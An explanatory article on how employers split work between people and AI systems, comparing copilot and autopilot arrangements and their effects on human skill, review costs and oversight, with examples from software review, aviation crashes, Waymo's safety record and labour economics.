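# Copilot or autopilot at work: what delegating tasks to AI does to human skill and oversight

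## What "copilot" and "autopilot" mean at work

Employers now use AI systems to write software, draft contracts, read medical scans and answer customers' letters, and they have to decide how to split this work between the system and their staff. In a copilot arrangement, a person does the task and the AI suggests, drafts or warns. In an autopilot arrangement, the AI does the task, and a person may monitor it, approve its actions or check a sample of its output, or may not be involved at all. Autopilot usually saves more labour per task, but it also removes the practice that keeps people able to do the work, judge it and take over when the system fails.

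Economists, engineers, doctors and employers disagree about how much that loss should count against the savings. Part of the disagreement is about facts: whether a human reviewer improves the result, whether experienced workers lose skill and beginners fail to gain it, and whether anyone can supervise a machine that is almost always right. The rest is about who would pay to keep people skilled and who is responsible for errors. Both sides often use the same few words to mean different things.

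### One task, five arrangements

Software companies usually have a second programmer review a change before it goes into the product. The reviewer looks for bugs and security holes, asks for corrections, and then approves the change or sends it back. An AI system can take part in this review in five ways, each of which leaves the human reviewer less to do than the one before.

1. Suggestion: the reviewer reads the whole change. The AI marks lines that look wrong, and the reviewer decides which marks to take seriously.
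2. Approval of each action: the AI carries out the review, but it stops before every action (posting a comment, rewriting a line, merging the change into the product) and waits for the reviewer's yes.
3. Final review: the AI works through the change without stopping and hands over a finished assessment. The reviewer reads it, looks at the code as far as seems necessary, and signs off.
4. Spot-checking: the AI reviews and merges changes by itself. A person reads a sample of them afterwards, perhaps one in twenty.
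5. No human review: the AI reviews and merges everything, and people learn of a bad change when something breaks.

Only suggestion counts as a copilot arrangement. Approving each of the AI's actions is a form of autopilot, even though the reviewer is busy all day and probably feels in charge. A reviewer who approves the AI's comment did not have to find the fault, and finding faults is the skill in question.

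The common phrase "human in the loop" makes a different distinction. It covers any arrangement in which a person must act before the AI's output takes effect, even if that act isn't an effective check. It therefore includes final review and excludes spot-checking. Oversight means a person's actual ability to notice, question, correct or stop what the system does. For example, a reviewer who approves two hundred actions an hour is in the loop but has very little oversight.

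An invented example shows the effect of moving down the list. Suppose a team produces 100 changes a week and each takes half an hour to read carefully. Reading them all takes 50 hours, while spot-checking one in twenty takes two and a half. If the AI's running costs are small, spot-checking raises the team's narrow efficiency at reviewing about twentyfold. Narrow efficiency here means output per unit of labour cost on today's tasks, without counting future skill or rare failures. The team also gets only a twentieth of the practice at reading code, because it used to practise during the hours it now saves. The saving is real and appears in this month's payroll, but the payroll doesn't show whether the effects on future skill and rare failures are large or trivial.

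### Two words from aviation

Both names come from flying. In 1914, Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic device that kept an aeroplane level, and later autopilots gradually took over more of the routine work of holding height and course. "Copilot" meant a person until much more recently. GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, gave the name to a programming assistant in 2021, and Microsoft then used it across its office software.

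An airliner's copilot is a fully qualified pilot who has trained on that type of aircraft, commonly flies every other leg while the captain monitors, and can land the plane alone if the captain falls ill. The first AI product called a copilot suggested the next few lines of code, but it could not have produced a usable program on its own. The name implied that it could take over from the programmer, who in fact had to supervise it.

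*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, defends the metaphor. It describes a copilot as working under human direction, conversing fluently, bringing skills that complement the pilot's, and taking over tasks as a backup when needed. It most emphasizes rank, with the pilot making the critical decisions and bearing final responsibility. This fairly describes how vendors intend people to use these products. The metaphor is weaker on competence, since a captain can rely on a copilot as a backup only because the copilot is licensed and trained.

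"Autopilot" is misleading in a different way. Two pilots are supposed to watch the autopilot in a cockpit, but in everyday speech a person "on autopilot" is paying no attention. An autopilot arrangement at work can mean that someone is watching the AI or that no one is.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Labour economists describe a job as a bundle of tasks, which a new technology can take over one at a time. An accountant records transactions, reconciles accounts, interprets tax rules and advises clients. If software does the first two, the accountant still has a job, but the daily work changes. In the usual terminology, a machine automates a task when it does the task in the worker's place, and augments the worker when it helps them do a task better or faster.

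In the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT economist David Autor (2026) distinguishes automation from collaboration by what happens to expertise. Automation removes the need for expertise but may leave the labour. Taxi drivers once had to know a city's streets, but navigation software now gives directions, so many more people can drive for hire. Collaboration removes the supporting tasks and leaves the expertise, as in accounting. The same task can be support in one job and the core of another, as adding up columns was for accountants and clerks respectively. Autor therefore warns that counting the tasks "exposed" to AI does not show whether automation or collaboration will follow.

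Other economists draw the line at wages. A working paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, sorts tasks into those that AI leaves alone, augments, automates or newly creates. Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* illustrates this with a nurse who uses AI to monitor patients and prepare documentation, still does the tasks that need a person, and gains a new one, reviewing care plans drafted by AI. In the paper's model, the whole wage bill for a fully automated task shifts from labour to capital, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) explains. Driving for hire therefore doesn't count as fully automated in this model, because drivers are still paid, although Autor counts it as automated because the expertise has gone. Autor's distinction is more useful for a question about human skill.

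The bundle also limits what an employer gains by automating a single task. Autor presents a formula from the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. Let *s* be the task's share of total cost, and let σ measure how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If a machine does the task in unlimited quantity for nothing, total output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

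When σ is one half, the exponent is 1. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise national output by only about 2%. By the same arithmetic, a programming team that spends a fifth of its budget on review would produce at most a quarter more if reviewing became free and perfect and nothing else changed.

Employers that adopt AI also change which tasks make up a job. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around the AI. Because these companies are Anthropic's customers, the findings probably reflect keen adopters more than business at large.

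### Two meanings of "deskilling"

The older meaning of "deskilling" refers to how jobs are designed. Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, made it famous in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution, move the planning into offices, and divide what remains into simple operations that cheaper workers can do. This saves the employer money on wages and training, and it weakens the workers' bargaining power because almost anyone can replace them. Historians who have looked for a general trend toward deskilling in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century industry find that some trades lost skill while others gained it.

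In current research on AI, "deskilling" more often means a person's loss of an ability. Some researchers suspect it in doctors who grew used to AI assistance during colonoscopies. This loss and the deskilling of a job can happen separately. When navigation software opened taxi driving to newcomers, the job needed less skill, but veteran drivers still knew the streets. A specialist can keep the same title, salary and duties through ten years of AI assistance and still be worse at the work when the software is down. Braverman's theory doesn't cover this case, because management has not redesigned the job.

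Never-skilling is when a beginner never acquires an ability because AI did the work that would have taught it. It differs from deskilling, which is the loss of an ability someone already had. Both reduce fallback skill, the ability to do or judge the task unaided when the AI fails or is unavailable.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to weaken the human skills it still depends on. The paper dealt with industrial control rooms and flight decks.

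In Bainbridge's account, designers automate work because human operators are slow and make mistakes. But designers can automate only what they can specify in advance. Operators keep the tasks nobody worked out how to automate, especially handling situations nobody foresaw, so automation leaves them with the harder part of the job.

People need to have done the easier part of the job often to do the harder part well. Manual skills fade without use. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they recall that knowledge quickly only if they use it regularly. An operator who has watched a plant run itself for years may be close to a novice when they have to take over. Bainbridge also saw that the first generation of automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running the process by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

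Between emergencies the operator has to monitor the system, which people do badly. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* cites a classic experiment in which even highly motivated people, watching a display for rare events, struggled to pay attention for more than about half an hour. An alarm can help, but somebody has to notice when it fails. If the company installed the computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. Later researchers added automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice and to miss what it does not flag.

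When something goes wrong, the operator has to step in without a clear picture of what the system has been doing. In 1985 the crew of China Airlines Flight 006 relied on the autopilot while dealing with an engine failure. The pilot became disoriented, and the Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the largest investment in training people. Airlines accept this and inject faults into simulator sessions so that crews practise diagnosis as well as manual flying.

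*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* calls the parallels with office work clear, but it also says that researchers understand very little about how handing parts of a job to AI affects the skills needed for it. The takeover problem looks milder in an office, because a reviewer who distrusts a software change can usually leave it until the next day, while a pilot in a dive must act immediately. But the loss of practice does not depend on how quickly someone must act, and a programmer who reads only the changes that the AI could not handle is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator.

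### How much people delegate in 2026

Software companies have gone furthest in delegating work to AI, and most of the figures come from the companies themselves. In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic reported in its filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026 (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). The average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers were spending more of their time directing and reviewing.

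The share of code written by AI doesn't show where a company falls on the five-step list. If Claude writes 90% of the code, engineers may still approve every action, or they may check only one change in twenty. A more relevant Anthropic figure comes from the company's rating of its AI research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work from end to end under supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AI either led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work. So people and AI still worked together on roughly two-thirds of it, even at a company with strong reasons to delegate.

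The fullest record of AI use outside the AI companies is the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies samples of conversations with Claude. It counts a conversation as automated when the user hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document") or only sends back corrections. It counts a conversation as augmented when the user works on the task with Claude, learns from it or has it check something. Anthropic (2026) found that 52% of conversations in its chat product in November 2025 were augmented and 45% automated, whereas automation had been slightly ahead in the previous edition. Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026, according to the March edition. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate much more. Anthropic classed 77% of that use as automated in the September 2025 edition.

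The newest edition, from June 2026, rates how much Claude decides for itself and gives no new overall split. It suggests that the chat figures understate delegation, because work has been moving to tools in which Claude runs for long stretches alone. Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat session that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth between the user and Claude. In Claude Code, a tool built for longer runs, the median session for the same kind of post has one human prompt. The two products differ in autonomy even when they run the same model, so product design seems to matter more than model ability. None of these counts measures what people do afterwards. Someone who asks for a translation in one line may then check every sentence of it, and the conversation would still count as automated in the index.

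Reviewing AI's work afterwards is becoming hard to fit into a working week. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. That figure covers only the agents that employees direct interactively. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same research that these agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person's input, and that the share of sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half the week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, but a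 team without enough time to read everything drifts from final review towards spot-checking.

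## The case for handing whole tasks to AI

A team that no longer reads everything its AI produces may be making a sensible choice. Several economists argue that a machine can do more good by taking over a whole task than by helping someone do it, and that people who want a human involved in every task overlook the people who benefit from removing the human. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

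### The Turing Transformation

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson warned in 2022 of a "Turing Trap", in which machines built to imitate people end up replacing them and wealth and power become concentrated. He and the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu wanted researchers to build tools that help people do new things. The University of Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb disagreed in *Do we want less automation?* (2023). They argued that automating some tasks can augment labour elsewhere, so automation and augmentation are not opposites.

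They set out the mechanism in a longer paper, *The Turing Transformation* (2023). It models a job made of two tasks, one that takes a rare skill and one that most people can do. Taxi driving was such a job before navigation software, and London's drivers studied for three or four years to learn to navigate the city. In the model, firms at first hire only people with the rare skill. Once a machine does the task that requires it, firms can hire almost anyone.

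Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 workers have the rare skill and each produces one unit of output a day, while another 200 lack it and earn 0.6 units a day elsewhere. A machine then takes over the skilled task, and all 300 spend the whole day on the job's remaining task. After subtracting the cost of the machine and the losses from splitting the job in two, each worker produces 0.9 units. If competition between employers raises wages to match this output, the 200 newcomers earn 50% more than before. The skilled workers, who could earn up to one unit, lose up to a tenth of it. Total labour income rises from at most 220 units to 270.

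The result depends on the 200 outsiders. If the skilled workers were the only ones available, the same machine would cut output from 100 units to 90. Firms wouldn't install it, but they could still bargain wages down by threatening to.

Diagnosis is the paper's most ambitious example. In 2021 the United States had about 760,000 physicians and surgeons, with a median income above $200,000, and 3 million registered nurses. If an AI could diagnose, many doctors would lose the skill that sets them apart, while nurses, pharmacists and paramedics could take on work now closed to them. Agrawal and colleagues write, "One worker's automation is another's augmentation." They add that computers and the internet should count as augmenting technologies, since they mostly did things people could not do. But both widened inequality, they argue, because educated workers were best placed to use them.

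The evidence for the transformation is weaker than the argument for it. Taxi drivers' wages fell, and Agrawal and colleagues compare about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018 with more than ten times as many Uber drivers. But many Uber drivers work only a few hours a week, so the headcount overstates the amount of new work. Their best field evidence comes from a call centre where AI suggested replies to customer-support agents, and the newest and weakest agents improved most. The agents could ignore the suggestions, so this was a copilot arrangement. It shows that AI can spread expertise, but not that removing the person from the task would do the same.

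Better AI may also undo the gains. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) models workers who either do a task themselves or delegate it. In many of its cases, inequality first falls and then rises as the technology improves. The Toronto economists reach a bleaker result in *Genius on Demand* (2025), where AI may completely displace routine workers in the long run if it becomes nearly as efficient as the best human experts. They also admitted in 2023 that the owners of AI might have enough market power to keep the gains for themselves. The newcomers in the example would then do the work for 0.6 units, as before.

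Other advocates accept that some workers will lose. *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours faster adoption of technology, responds to a report that calls for AI to collaborate with workers. That report warns that robots will install cable and devalue the electricians who do it now. ITIF replies that automation should be judged by its effect on society, which can produce the same output with less labour. In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) say the historical record contradicts the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that automation raises productivity and then everyone's wages. ITIF's point about output and Acemoglu and Johnson's point about wages could both be right, but an electrician would reasonably care more about wages.

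### Why the whole task

One reason for a firm to hand a whole task to AI, rather than automate it and keep someone involved, is that the person's time is worth more elsewhere. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one badly done task spoils the product. When a machine takes over a task, the worker can spend the freed hours on the remaining ones.

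Suppose a job has two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. A worker who splits the day evenly produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one task at a quality of 0.5, the worker can spend the whole day on the other, and output doubles to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, although the machine is no better than the worker was. Even a machine with a quality of 0.3 would raise output to 0.3. But the gain shrinks with every hour the worker spends watching the machine. Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise in such jobs because automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, though this protects workers only while some tasks remain.

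A similar argument supports handing AI several steps in a row. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, treat production as a sequence of steps. They find that AI tends to carry out adjacent steps, and that a step is more likely to go to AI if its neighbours already have. On this account, a firm that requires human approval after every step loses some of the benefit of automating the steps on either side.

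### When review pays

Whether a reviewer is worth the time is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that contain an error, *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of one review. On narrow efficiency alone, review pays only if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose 5% of outputs contain an error, the reviewer catches 60% of them, and a review costs $20. If an error costs $500, the average review saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $500 = $15, which is $5 less than it costs. If an error costs $5,000, the average review saves $150, which is $130 more than it costs. A review breaks even when an error costs about $667.

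The break-even point rises as the AI improves. It is about $3,300 when 1% of outputs contain errors, and about $33,000 when 0.1% do. A firm that applies the rule every year will therefore withdraw its reviewers from one kind of work after another without ever deciding to do without people. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the errors. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes a model by Bastani and Cachon in which paying people to stay vigilant becomes prohibitively expensive as AI grows more reliable. The benefit of review falls further if reviewers mistakenly change good answers.

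The rule also favours reviewing selectively. Suppose that an error would cost $5,000 in each of ten outputs and $500 in each of another ninety, and that the error rate is the same for all 100. Reviewing all of them costs $2,000 and saves $2,850, a net gain of $850. Reviewing only the ten costs $200 and saves $1,500, a net gain of $1,300. This works only if the firm can identify those ten in advance.

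The rule is a sound guide to this month's budget, but like any measure of narrow efficiency, it leaves out future skill. The $20 also buys the reviewer some practice, and the value of that practice depends on how fast skill fades and whether the employee stays.

Rare disasters are easy to miss because *L* is an average. Suppose 9,999 errors in 10,000 cost $500 each and the remaining one costs $10 million. The true average loss is about $1,500, so a review saves $45 and pays for itself. But a firm that has processed 20,000 outputs has seen only about 1,000 errors, and there is a roughly 90% chance that none was the disaster. In that case, the firm correctly calculates an average loss of $500 from accurate records and wrongly stops reviewing.

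A firm using the rule leaves out harm to third parties for a different reason, because it counts only the losses it bears itself. If an insurer's AI wrongly rejects a claim, the insurer may lose an hour handling a complaint while the patient goes without an operation. The rule can still apply here, but someone has to make the insurer count the patient's loss.

### Skills that nobody misses

Some skills have no future value once a machine does the task. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) argue for AI that collaborates with experts, but they accept this. (Manyika works at Google.) Most new drivers will never master a clutch and a manual gearbox, and Autor and Manyika think it would be ridiculous to collaborate with a car's transmission or to pilot an office lift from floor to floor. On a larger scale, Agrawal and colleagues recall that more than 200,000 Americans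 once worked as telephone switchboard operators. Automatic switches eliminated almost all of those jobs, and no telephone company keeps reserve operators practised in the work.

Farming shows that most of a society can lose a skill and be richer for it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* notes that agriculture employed 80% to 90% of Americans in the eighteenth century and employs less than 2% today. It also acknowledges that such transitions cause real hardship for some workers. Most of the farmers' descendants could not bring in a harvest, but they still eat well. Someone who objects to AI because it erodes a skill therefore needs to explain what the skill will be needed for.

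The best reply is that the gearbox is an unusually easy case. When an automatic transmission fails, the car stops and the driver calls a garage. Knowing how to use a clutch wouldn't help. Autor and Manyika argue that fading human ability does no harm if the machine works flawlessly, or if its failure doesn't create an emergency that a person must deal with at once. Changing gears also teaches a driver very little else. A junior lawyer who drafts contracts, however, learns which clauses cause trouble and later uses that knowledge to judge other people's drafts, so an employer can't tell whether a skill is obsolete by looking only at the task it was used for.

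### Expertise for people who had none

Autor and Manyika point out that experts are expensive, inconsistent and unevenly spread, with the worst shortages in poorer communities and countries. People who warn about losing expertise tend to assume that an expert was available. For someone who can't get a lawyer or a doctor, the fair comparison is between AI and nothing. Requiring a qualified person to approve every answer would still leave them without help.

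Agrawal and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others which found that machine translation increased exports by eBay sellers by 17.5%. Few small sellers would have hired a translator for each listing. Agrawal and colleagues also describe a British landscaper with poor literacy whose mentor used OpenAI's technology to turn his ungrammatical message into a polite email to a client. It seems unreasonable to make him practise writing before he can use that help.

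However, people who lack expertise are also the least able to notice when the AI is wrong. According to Autor and Manyika, experts use chatbots to test their own ideas, while novices often treat them as oracles, and in fields such as law the tools can mislead novices badly. The eBay seller has some protection, because a buyer who receives the wrong item complains and the seller loses one sale. A tenant who relies on a mistaken account of an eviction notice may discover the mistake in court. Expertise from AI is most clearly a gain when the user can recognise a bad result or when a mistake would do little harm.

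### Skipping the dangerous stage

Advocates of full automation sometimes use the worry about inattentive supervisors to support their own case. They argue that if people can't reliably watch a machine that is nearly always right, engineers should skip the stage at which the machine works but still needs watching, because that stage is the worst one.

Google's car project acted on this reasoning. In 2013 it had employees try a system that drove the car but needed them to take over when alerted. Cameras in the cars filmed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at speeds of up to 56 miles an hour. John Krafcik, who by then ran the project's successor, Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that the footage was frightening and that drivers struggled to take over because they had lost track of their surroundings. The company dropped the product and worked on cars that need no driver. *Waymo's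 driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, describes the same problem with the driver-assistance systems on sale today: supervising them is monotonous, attention flags, and many drivers trust them too much.

Waymo's record since then is the best evidence for the argument. The latest peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), compares 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving on the same types of road in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, airbag deployments or suspected serious injuries. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common. eWeek's *Waymo's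 Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the overall reduction in suspected serious injuries as 85%.

Waymo's own researchers carried out that study, so the independent one by IIHS deserves more weight than its smaller numbers alone would justify. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, which show 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, or about three where human drivers would have had 58.

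Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because many driverless cars are empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes happened with nobody in the car. Among crashes of comparable severity, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, against 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, which removes about two-fifths of the difference. But Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into it, and this imbalance is hard to attribute to empty seats.

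The record has other limits. The cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence, since at the national average human drivers would have had only three or four in 271 million miles. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can say whether Waymo's rivals do as well. The comparison is also with ordinary drivers in whatever cars they own, so it doesn't test whether an attentive person with the best driver assistance would do better than Waymo's cars.

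Autor and Manyika object to skipping stages. They compare imperfect automation to jumping halfway across a canyon, which is not a first step towards jumping the whole way. General Motors tried to skip stages in 1984 with a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, where the robots fitted Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and spray-painted one another. The company closed the plant in 1992. Waymo did not really skip the middle stage, because paid test drivers supervised its cars for much of the time between the project's start in 2009 and its first driverless rides for the public in 2020. Keeping customers out of that dangerous stage took a decade and an owner willing to wait, and few firms that buy an AI system for their claims department have either.

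### What has to be true

The case for full delegation holds where failures are rare or cause only small losses, including losses to outsiders. Singh and colleagues distinguish an AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). Demonstrations mostly show capability, but an employer deciding whether to remove the human reviewer needs to know about reliability, and needs enough experience with the system to have seen the failures that cause large losses.

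The system must also be able to fail safely without a person taking over. Singh and colleagues note that a Waymo car facing an ambiguous road asks a remote specialist for guidance. But the car can stop while it waits, so nobody has to take the wheel within seconds. An office system can work the same way if it sets aside the claims it can't handle and the claimants can wait. A hospital that lets AI read its scans but counts on its radiologists to take over whenever the system is down does not meet this condition, however accurate the AI is, because the radiologists still need the skill to read scans themselves.

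## The case for keeping people in the work

A hospital's AI system can give radiologists less practice at a skill the hospital still needs from them during an outage. Autor and Manyika base much of their case for collaboration on situations like this. They argue that automation is supposed to make a person's expertise unnecessary, and that it has failed to do so if that person must stand by to prevent a catastrophe. Someone then has to make sure that the person keeps the expertise.

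### Tools that replace expertise and tools that multiply it

Autor and Manyika sort tools by what they require of the user. A dishwasher is an automation tool, because it works without supervision and its owner needs no skill at washing up. A stethoscope or a chainsaw is a collaboration tool. It multiplies its user's expertise, so it is useless or dangerous to someone who has none. Many products combine the two. A modern car, for example, changes gear by itself, but its blind-spot warnings help the driver. AI can work either way, but not both at once on the same task, so designers and employers have to choose.

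An autopilot has to be more reliable than a copilot because it has no expert beside it to catch its mistakes. Nobody would tolerate an automated toll booth that occasionally overcharged drivers by $10,000. A tool that assists an expert, such as a builder's laser level, only has to help the builder make a squarer frame than they could by eye. An AI that is right nine times in ten could therefore be valuable as a copilot even if it is too unreliable to be an autopilot.

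Autor and Manyika think it is a mistake to sell a failed autopilot as a copilot, because a system built to produce finished answers leaves the user to accept or override each one. Two doctors who disagree, by contrast, can talk until they find what one of them has overlooked. Their main evidence is an experiment in which radiologists did no better on average when they could see an AI's predictions. That AI could not discuss its answers or take in a patient's history. They praise the different design of AMIE, a Google research prototype that holds a conversation modelled on a primary-care visit, asks follow-up questions when it is unsure and explains its reasoning. Their objection is to one way of designing AI, so it may weaken as designs change.

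### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections, according to the *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, France's air-accident investigator. The report found that the crew then made control inputs that destabilised the plane and did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. The plane climbed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never referred to it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. AeroSafety World (2012) reports that the plane went from cruising flight at 35,000 feet to the sea within four and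 a half minutes. All 228 people on board died.

Autor and Manyika take their reading of the crash from David Mindell, an engineer and historian at MIT. The aircraft was still flyable, and the crew could have recovered by lowering the nose and keeping the wings level. But they were startled, faced at least nineteen warning and caution messages, and had little recent experience of flying by hand. Autor and Manyika see two failures. The autopilot did all the routine flying, then gave the crew a confusing burst of alarms when they most needed help. It was also so good that the pilots were out of practice.

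In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, reversing a 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the judges did not rule out pilot error but found that nobody had properly prepared the crew for such a complex failure. They faulted Airbus for underestimating the sensor problem and Air France for not providing training. Both companies said they would appeal. Investigators had already called for mandatory training in manual flying at high altitude, according to The Independent.

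"Out of practice" implies that the pilots once had the skill and lost it. The court's findings suggest that they may never have had this particular skill, which would make the crash a case of never-skilling as well as deskilling. Flying by hand on more routine flights would maintain a pilot's general touch, but it would seldom teach anyone to handle a sudden loss of airspeed readings at 35,000 feet. Pilots can learn that in a simulator. Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) notes that regulators changed the rules on airspeed sensors and pilot training after the crash. Airlines kept using autopilots. Air France 447 is therefore good evidence that people who serve as the last safeguard need practice, but weaker evidence that they must get it by doing the everyday work themselves.

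### The head-up display

Autor and Manyika offer another cockpit device, the head-up display, as an example of a better tool. It is a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight that lays flight data over the view outside. It combines the plane's direction, pitch, power and airspeed into a single graphic, the flight-path vector, so the pilot doesn't have to piece this information together from several instruments. Pilots use the display mainly for take-offs, approaches and landings in poor visibility, and they keep their hands on the controls throughout, so they practise flying every time they use it. If the screen freezes during a landing, the pilot loses some information but is already flying the plane, so there is no sudden handover.

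Autor and Manyika add that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with a head-up display than when an automatic system lands the plane. They give no figures, and airlines may use the two systems in different weather, so this is weak evidence. The advantage of having no handover doesn't depend on this comparison.

However, a head-up display gives the pilot information and leaves the pilot to decide what to do. The stethoscope and the laser level also leave the decision to the user. Most AI copilots offer a conclusion, such as a diagnosis, a paragraph or a block of code. A programmer who accepts a block of code has skipped the part of the task that the pilot still performs. Tools like the head-up display therefore make a good case for AI that shows an expert what to look at, but a much weaker one for AI that drafts the answer for the expert to approve.

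### Bargaining power

Keeping people in the work also affects their bargaining power. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) draws on the economics of contracts, in which whoever controls an asset essential to production has bargaining power. For most of history, much of the valuable knowledge in a business was in its workers' heads, and the employer could not own it or transfer it to someone else. That gave workers income and a say in decisions. Once a company has the same knowledge in software, it can own and copy that knowledge and use it without them.

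A rich, fully automated economy could still share its output with everyone, but people whose labour nobody needed would be in a weak position if those who controlled the machines stopped sharing. In Brynjolfsson's trap, people without power cannot improve their position. He accepts that automation raises productivity but objects that technologists, managers and governments all have too much incentive to pursue it.

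He also thinks that imitating people is the less valuable use of machines. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their herding, weaving and pottery, they would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since has come from goods and services that did not exist in their time, and people had to do new kinds of work to provide them.

The bargaining argument is sound, but a copilot arrangement gives workers bargaining power only if they contribute something that the AI can't. Workers have leverage when the employer can't manage without them. If an AI could do the whole task and the employer keeps a person on it anyway, the employer can still threaten to remove that person, and the worker's pay will reflect that.

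### Pro-worker AI

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate the definition with three imaginary products for aircraft mechanics, an occupation of 161,000 people in the United States with median pay of $79,000.

The Automator uses cameras and sensors to guide people without a mechanic's training through an inspection. Airlines would no longer need to pay for mechanics' scarce knowledge, so wages would fall. The Assistant suggests which tests a trained mechanic should run, based on photographs and diagnostic data the mechanic sends. It also generates practice cases, much like a flight simulator. It helps novices most, which could expose experienced mechanics to more competition. Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain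 spacecraft, and it threatens almost nobody because hardly anyone maintains spacecraft yet.

Only Liftoff clearly meets the definition of pro-worker technology. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that technology is unambiguously pro-worker only when it creates new tasks that need new expertise. Such tasks have been plentiful in the past. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But after 1980 the new work went disproportionately to professionals and managers, and it did little for the factory and office workers whom machines had displaced.

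The real examples are more modest. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, has a tool that helps engineers diagnose faults and reportedly halves the time they need to write maintenance reports, but there are no data on its effect on wages. The best-documented case is a Chinese delivery platform's chatbot, which converts between speech and text for couriers with impaired hearing. It brought their customer reviews level with those of other couriers. The chatbot did the part of the job that these couriers couldn't do, which made their skill at the rest matter more.

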